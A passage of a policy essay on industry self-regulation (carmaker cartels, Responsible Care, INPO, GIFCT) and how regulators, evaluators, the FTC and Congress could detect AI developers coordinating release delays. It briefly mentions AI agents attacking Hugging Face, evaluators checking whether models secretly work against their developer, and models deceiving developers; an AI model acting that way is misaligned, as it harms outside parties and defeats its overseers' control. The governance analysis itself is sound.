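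From June 2009 to October 2014 the companies also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of average consumption. If they agreed on a 16-litre tank and a refill every 16,000 kilometres, for example, no car could use more than a litre per 1,000 kilometres on average, so each company would know roughly how much cleaning its rivals' cars could do. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021), the companies had technology that could clean emissions better than the law required, and they removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would use it fully.

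Customers could see a car's tank size but not the agreement behind it. The European Commission inspected the companies' offices in 2017, and its case depended heavily on their cooperation. Daimler revealed the cartel and avoided a fine that Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* puts at about €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million after a 45% reduction for cooperating, and BMW paid about €373 million. All three admitted taking part. Both fines also reflect a 20% reduction, which the Commission granted because it had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development.

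The Commission did not decide whether the cars met emissions standards, and it dropped a charge about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* reported that BMW stressed the dropped charges and the absence of any finding that it had cheated on emissions tests. But a company can obey the law and still agree with its rivals to do no more than the law requires.

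The Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about eight kinds of joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) gives the reasons:

- A standard filler neck meant that any bottle or pump would fit any car, and did not appear to make the cleaning less effective.
- The companies could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to demand more.
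- They could plan the supply of AdBlue if they shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, aggregated form.
- They could prepare a common position on future laws, but not use those discussions to coordinate what they sold.

AI developers could apply much of this directly. A common format for incident reports resembles the filler neck, and a minimum hacking test resembles the requirements for parts. An agreed estimate of how much testing a typical model needs would be more like the tank.

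Good compliance programmes do not always catch the shift from legal to illegal coordination. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. The association's share was €500,000, for organising meetings and contacts. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into new ones. Bird & Bird's *EU – How could this happen?* notes that the companies had trained their staff in competition law, and that legal discussions of a directive had gradually expanded into commercial strategy. The arrangement lasted from 2002 to 2017, and again a participant, Mercedes-Benz, revealed it.

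In both cases, one company could avoid a large fine by exposing the others. An antitrust exemption for AI safety would remove that incentive for the conduct it covered, because that conduct would be legal and there would be no fine to avoid. Congress would need to replace the incentive with another, such as a reward for employees who report that a joint limit is a sham.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

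In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 14% had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% a decade earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations adopt codes like Responsible Care in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

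Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended management practices, which were public, but it set no performance targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and might in principle have complied by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies that lagged could expect embarrassment in front of their peers, and later some offers of help. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

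King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme could work without sanctions. They could do so because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

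When King and Lenox added up pollution, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They based the weights on the amount whose accidental release triggers an emergency report. That amount is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

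Next they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year. A paint factory that emitted 130 units when similar factories emitted 100 did worse than expected, while a much larger plant might emit 300 and still do better than expected. They combined the facilities' results into a score for each company, measured how the scores changed from year to year, and compared members with non-members. They also ran an analysis that accounted for lasting differences between companies that the data did not capture.

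Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than the rest of the industry, even though the heavier polluters had the most room to improve.

They suggest that a common code can hide differences between companies. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could tell the careful from the careless. Membership also offers some protection if a company later has to show that it followed accepted practice. This explanation is plausible, but emissions data can't show why managers acted as they did. Because members chose to join, something else that changed over time may also have slowed their improvement. The safest conclusion is that the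 programme did not produce the improvement it promised, at least in toxic emissions.

King and Lenox mention one reason for the lack of sanctions that matters for AI. Competition law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on members who break a joint agreement, so the association may have been lenient partly because its lawyers were cautious.

#### Adding outside inspectors

In 2002, Lenox still doubted that a programme without enforcement could work, while members such as Georgia-Pacific considered the programme effective (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the study had helped to reform the programme, and he listed impartial evaluation among the requirements for an effective programme.

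Certification seems to have achieved less than hoped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared emissions between 1996 and 2010 at 821 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

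Accidents are rare, so a study of this kind could miss a modest benefit. The auditors also examined how companies managed safety, and a factory with excellent paperwork can still have leaky pipes. The White House accord may repeat this weakness, because it calls for outside auditors to assess developers' controls but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

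In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators got the reactor under control, but a warning about the problem never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators misread what was happening, and the reactor core partly melted. By the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such warnings and inspect plants.

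Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant watching people work. INPO then grades the plant. The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how chief executives learned at a private annual meeting how their plants compared with everyone else's. The executives took this seriously because they believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

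The public can't read the inspection reports or see the grades. An advocacy group, Critical Mass, sued for INPO reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had received in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. But the NRC can read INPO's findings, and it has its own inspectors at every plant. The secret is therefore shallow in Pozen's sense, because the public knows that the inspections happen and a public official can compare the results with independent evidence.

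Peer pressure alone had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company still had not changed its approach to running the plant, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. INPO may rarely need to do this, since every executive knows that it can.

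The operators also face financial pressure to run their plants safely. They own a mutual insurance company that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. And since 1975, federal law has required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial reason, as well as a reputational one, to care about safety at the others' plants.

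Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and every operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with. The system also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The leak had continued for years despite visits by both INPO and the NRC.

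### Platforms with a common blacklist

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. A hash lets a company recognise a file without receiving a copy. When one company adds a hash, the others can look for the same file on their own services and decide whether to remove it. In 2017 the companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database.

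The case for sharing is good. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Users uploaded the video repeatedly, often with small changes to avoid detection. Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions through the database, so other companies didn't have to find each one themselves.

But outsiders couldn't inspect the database, and most people whose posts disappeared couldn't tell that it was involved. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek used "cartel" for arrangements in which platforms remove material together without adequate oversight. She accepted that some cooperation was necessary, particularly for small companies that couldn't afford to do the work alone. But she objected that cooperation spread the largest companies' judgments across the internet while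 making it harder to see who had made them.

Suppose a human rights group uploads a video of an execution as evidence of a war crime. A reviewer at one company mistakes it for propaganda and adds its hash to the shared database. Two other companies then remove the video. To the group, three companies seem to have judged it independently, although only one reviewer watched it. The group can appeal to each company, but those appeals may not correct the database entry.

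douek contrasted this with images of child sexual abuse, where the law gives a much clearer definition of what is illegal and an outside organisation helps to run the shared lists. "Terrorist content" is more contested. GIFCT has since become a separate non-profit, publishes annual reports and has an advisory committee with members from governments and civil society. These changes answer part of the criticism. Advisers can't overrule the companies, though, and without regular independent checks of the entries nobody outside knows how often the database is wrong.

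The shared lists that AI developers might use against model copying raise nearly the same problem.

### Which features seem to matter

| Case | Penalty for doing too little | Outside verification | Public regulator in the background | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers | None known; the agreement discouraged doing more | None | California could require devices but relied on the industry's estimates | None |
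| German carmakers | None known | None | EU law set a minimum; the Commission could fine collusion | None for pollution |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Compulsory from 2005 | Pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the code | Reputation only |
| INPO | Low grades, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | The NRC reads the findings and inspects plants itself | The NRC can close a plant | Reputation, mutual insurance and federal law |
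| GIFCT | None known for a wrong entry | No regular independent audit of entries | Governments press for removals; none runs the database | Reputation only |

Responsible Care and INPO make the most useful comparison. Both followed a disaster, covered companies that shared a bad reputation, and relied on executives shaming one another in private. But INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant. INPO checked what people did at each plant, and a bad grade could cost the operator money. Responsible Care eventually added outside checks but lacked most of INPO's other features, and the studies found no clear benefit. Verification seems to do little if companies face no consequences for failing or if inspectors check the wrong thing.

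A shared reputation is a limited incentive for safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave prevention to the others. Shared financial liability reduces this temptation. If a cyberattack using developer A's model did $3 billion of damage, and the law made developers B and C pay $500 million each, they would have a strong reason to check A's safeguards before its next release. They would also have a reason to help A hide the cause of the attack, so shared liability works best when somebody outside the group can investigate.

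The two carmaker cases suggest testing instead whether a company remains free to do better than the others and to tell the public. Outsiders can apply this test without knowing what was said in meetings. INPO's members could always run a safer plant than their neighbours, while the American carmakers needed permission to announce a better device.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how often private coordination works. The carmakers are well known because someone caught them. Cartels that nobody exposes go unrecorded, and so, usually, does quiet cooperation that prevents an accident. Because INPO had a strong regulator, insurers and shared liability all at once, we can't tell from its history which of them a new body could do without. The cases are better evidence of how coordination can go wrong and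 of the conditions under which it has apparently worked.

INPO was also easier to run because most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without learning how to take its customers. AI developers compete directly, and an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a great deal of commercial value. Peer inspection among AI developers would therefore have to rely on people who don't work for a rival.

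An inspection every two years would also miss most models, since developers now release new ones every few months. The government's testing office has no power to shut anything down, so a standards body that found a problem as serious as Peach Bottom's would have no regulator comparable to the NRC to turn to. The developers are better placed than INPO was in that there are only a few of them, and outsiders can test any model already on sale, which they can't do with a reactor.

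King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because members and non-members had reported the same kinds of emissions data since before the programme began. No comparable data exist for AI. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI starts work in 2027, researchers will need data on serious incidents from both members and non-members to tell whether it made models safer. The data will have to be collected in the same way for both groups, beginning before the Authority opens.

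## Disclosure laws, outside evaluators and public investigations

California requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, whether or not they belong to an industry body, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Researchers will see only anonymised totals. Neither law requires a developer to report an agreement with a rival.

Suppose developer A's new model fails a hacking test. On 1 February 2027, A's chief executive phones B's, and they agree to hold back both companies' new models until 1 May. They write nothing down, and staff at both companies keep using the models internally. A, which is publicly traded, tells its customers that it is "taking more time to test". B, which is privately owned, tells its customers nothing. Who would find out about the call, and what could they do?

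### State and European disclosure rules

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) impose almost identical main duties. Both apply most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and I assume that A and B each earn more than that.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
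|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each release | The same | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; document the model |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
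| Who receives the private reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Confidentiality | Reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from public records requests | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who manage serious safety risks | No rule in the Act; general state labour law applies | An EU directive protects employees and contractors |
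| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to disclose dealings with competitors | None | None | None |

For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the European maximum is $600 million, while California's is one twenty-thousandth of its revenue.

#### California

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If developers A and B had published a joint standard, A would have to describe how it used the standard, but not what B had promised in return.

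The law exposes more about a joint release than about a joint delay, because a developer has to publish the release report only when it makes a model available to others. A therefore doesn't have to publish one in February. On 1 May it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and readers might learn about the hacking test three months late. If A and B had instead agreed to release early, the reports would have come out with the models, and outsiders could have asked why both companies went ahead.

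The failed test is not a reportable incident either, because an incident generally must involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The state would learn something from the summary of risks from internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

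A is most likely to break the law through its announcement. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A's statement that it is "taking more time to test" is true but doesn't mention B. No court has decided whether such an omission is misleading. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, and would have a much easier case if A had said that it decided by itself.

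SB 53's whistleblower rules would give little help to an engineer who overheard the call. They protect reports of a serious danger to the public or a violation of SB 53, and a delay after a failed test probably reduces the danger. The rules would probably protect the engineer if the two executives had instead agreed to release a dangerous model. California's general whistleblower law is more useful here because it covers suspected violations of other laws, and a 2020 federal law protects employees and contractors who report criminal antitrust violations.

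Some powerful models may also fall outside the state laws, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's published training figures include everything the laws count, most of its 2026 models are below that threshold and would not need release reports. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

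#### New York

New York's version has a new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It is small so far, with its first full-time hire reported in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help it review safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The state attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

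Large developers have to register with DIGIT, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5% or more. Registration doesn't require developers to name competitors they have agreements with. Large developers also have to send DIGIT summaries of the risks from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the current deadline as 30 days after the end of each quarter. A's and B's summaries for January to March would therefore be due on 30 April, the day before their delay ended. An official who read both might notice that each company had a powerful model it wasn't selling, but the summaries don't have to include planned launch dates.

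The Act does let DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so DIGIT could add a question to the quarterly form about whether the company has discussed the timing or scope of a release with another developer. This may be the quickest legal way to get the information, since it wouldn't need a new statute. A and B could object that the Act concerns catastrophic risk and not competition, although a joint decision about a dangerous model concerns both. Their lawyers would also dislike disclosing a possible antitrust violation. But the question is partly meant as a deterrent, because executives who expected to answer it might avoid discussing launch dates with other developers.

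From 1 January 2028, Illinois will add a requirement that large developers commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor might notice that nothing in A's framework required a delay until 1 May. California has regulated auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes strict rules, including a ban on auditing companies in which the auditor has an interest that could impair its objectivity. Auditors were due to face compulsory registration in 2029, but Governor Newsom has ordered the state to speed up the work and has raised the possibility of stationing approved auditors inside developers.

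#### The European Union

The AI Office is the regulator most likely to know that the withheld models exist. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company that intends to sell a model in the EU to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The notice doesn't have to mention B or explain a delay.

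But the Office can ask for an explanation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its new powers to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), one set of questions covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Requests to model providers must concern compliance with the AI Act. The Office could probably still ask A why it is holding back a model, because the reason is part of how A manages risk, and A could be fined for a misleading answer.

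The AI Act doesn't make it an offence to withhold a model. The Commission's competition department would have to handle such a case, and confidentiality rules may limit what the AI Office can tell it. An informant could report to both. The EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of either competition law or the AI Act, and the Commission has opened a confidential tool for reporting breaches of the Act.

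The voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act.

Telling a regulator is also different from telling the public, or even its representatives. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of the Act's leading authors there, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them about their incidents before making them public. If the officials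 are right, Benifei didn't know about a briefing that the Commission had received.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator with nearly the same access as an employee might see the message in which A's chief executive tells the launch team to wait until May, even without suspecting anything beforehand. That depends on the evaluator's contract.

In September 2026, Amodei promised that evaluators at Anthropic would have employee-like access and could publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI similarly promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that by early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. It told Reuters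 that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

#### Access and scope

Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand called it the best news of the week, while Jacob Krell thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably miss things. Krell is probably right about a general audit, but a small team could still discover that developers had jointly delayed a release if asked to examine release decisions.

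OpenAI's agreements of 16 November were narrower. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment is still under discussion |
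| Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. So if B were OpenAI, an evaluator would probably learn of the call only by accident. Transluce may learn more about release decisions in early 2027, when a planned second assessment would cover how test results affect them.

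Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and that evaluators often get little information or time. Even with good access, a test may not predict how a model will behave elsewhere, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This matters less for detecting an agreement between developers, which depends more on access to emails and calendars than on reliable tests.

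#### Publication

Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that the launch had been delayed because a competitor was also waiting. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the findings. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, which would almost certainly include a competitor's launch date, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

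When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and reported that the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in, and that this had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. An evaluator who discovered a joint delay by two companies would have the same worry and would risk offending both.

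METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a better model for finding agreements between developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. An evaluator who sees several companies' release decisions could notice that two have chosen the same date for no technical reason. But Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and keep evaluators from passing information between competitors, but it would also prevent them from comparing the companies' decisions. Separate teams could instead send their findings on release decisions to a public official, who could compare them.

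#### Money and independence

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators. One condition is that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer they assess, which Accenture doesn't seem to meet. Faculty may still do honest work, but a report that embarrassed Anthropic could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

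Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. This removes one conflict of interest, but it limits the work to what donors will fund. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that evaluators need a viable business model. A compulsory fee on developers, paid through a public body that chose the evaluators, would address both problems. From 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act.

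Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The dismissals could also discourage an engineer who knew about the call between A and B from telling an evaluator.

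### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can demand messages that an outside evaluator never sees. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) and Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. The investigation began in the summer, before the public knew about it.

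A source told Reuters that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony, including from the evaluator METR (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*). A confidentiality clause in an evaluator's contract doesn't override a valid legal demand, so if METR had notes about a joint delay that it couldn't publish, the FTC could obtain them. Evaluators might respond by taking fewer notes, or developers' employees might tell them less.

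The investigation isn't about coordination, as far as anyone outside the agency knows. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC has not announced any violations. A senior official quoted in ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* said the agency was not telling the companies to stop. But in 2024 the FTC studied the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could use the same kind of inquiry to make A and B describe their contacts.

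The FTC's power over broken promises comes from the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose developer A's framework promises that A decides each release solely on its own test results. If A then waits until 1 May because developer B has promised to wait too, the FTC could argue that A's promise was false. The FTC would find a vaguer framework harder to challenge, which gives companies an incentive to promise less.

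The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. The agency could challenge the agreement itself under its separate power over unfair methods of competition. It normally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so customers might hear nothing until it brought a case or announced a settlement.

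OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure in 2025. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If B were OpenAI and its directors had chosen 1 May because it suited the sales team, the attorneys general would have good reason to question them.

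### Congress and investors

Congress is more likely to investigate in 2027 than it was in 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and Lau and colleagues report that their oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could subpoena both chief executives and ask them under oath whether they had discussed release dates. Trade secrecy isn't generally a valid reason to refuse, and the committee can publish what it learns, so it can inform the public better than most regulators can.

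The committee can't fine anyone for the agreement or order a model's release, though it can propose a law. Enforcing a subpoena can be slow. If A's chief executive refused to answer, the committee could ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but an administration that has praised AI companies for their self-policing might decline. The committee could instead ask a court to order the testimony, which has sometimes taken years. A three-month delay would be long over by then, though the testimony might still come before the next one.

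Investors have a narrower interest in the call. American companies with listed shares must publish regular reports and disclose certain events, including major agreements outside their ordinary business, within four business days. An agreement counts only if it is enforceable, and a promise over the phone to keep products off the market probably isn't. Silence alone doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud, as the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), but a half-truth can. If A warned in its next quarterly report that testing "could" delay a launch when it had already delayed one, shareholders might sue.

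A could avoid that lawsuit by disclosing the delay without mentioning B. The agreement matters to shareholders mainly because A could owe triple damages if someone discovered it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate misleading reports and seek penalties, but its job is to protect investors. A hospital harmed by a weak joint limit would have no claim unless it owned A's shares. B is a private company, so it doesn't have to file the regular reports.

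### Who learns what about the call

| Forum | What it learns | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A's announcement, then summaries of both companies' tests | February, then 1 May | Ask questions or change supplier |
| California officials | Risks from internal use, but nothing about the call | Usually every three months | The attorney general can sue over missing or misleading documents |
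| New York officials | The same | By 30 April | Require more reporting; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| EU AI Office | That the models exist, and the reason for the delay if it asks | Within two weeks of the companies knowing that training will pass the threshold; later for the reason | Demand documents, order changes and fine breaches of the AI Act |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly the real reason, if their contract covers release decisions | During the delay | Publish what the contract allows |
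| FTC | Messages and testimony, if it asks | Probably months later | Order changes and sue over deception or unfair competition |
| Congress | The same, if a committee asks | Probably months later | Publish the evidence and change the law |
| SEC and shareholders | The delay's effect on A's business | A's next quarterly report | Seek penalties or damages for misleading statements |

The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord might find evidence of coordination, but nobody has required them to examine the companies' contacts with competitors. In a private antitrust suit, lawyers could obtain the companies' phone records if the case reached discovery.

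None of these forums would automatically receive an account of the call. The ones that can compel testimony would first need a reason to ask for it, such as an engineer's tip or two models released on the same day after unexplained delays. An evaluator could provide a reason without revealing secrets. If Apollo reported that a developer had refused to confirm why it postponed a launch, the FTC or a congressional committee would know to ask the developer's chief executive, under oath, for the reason.
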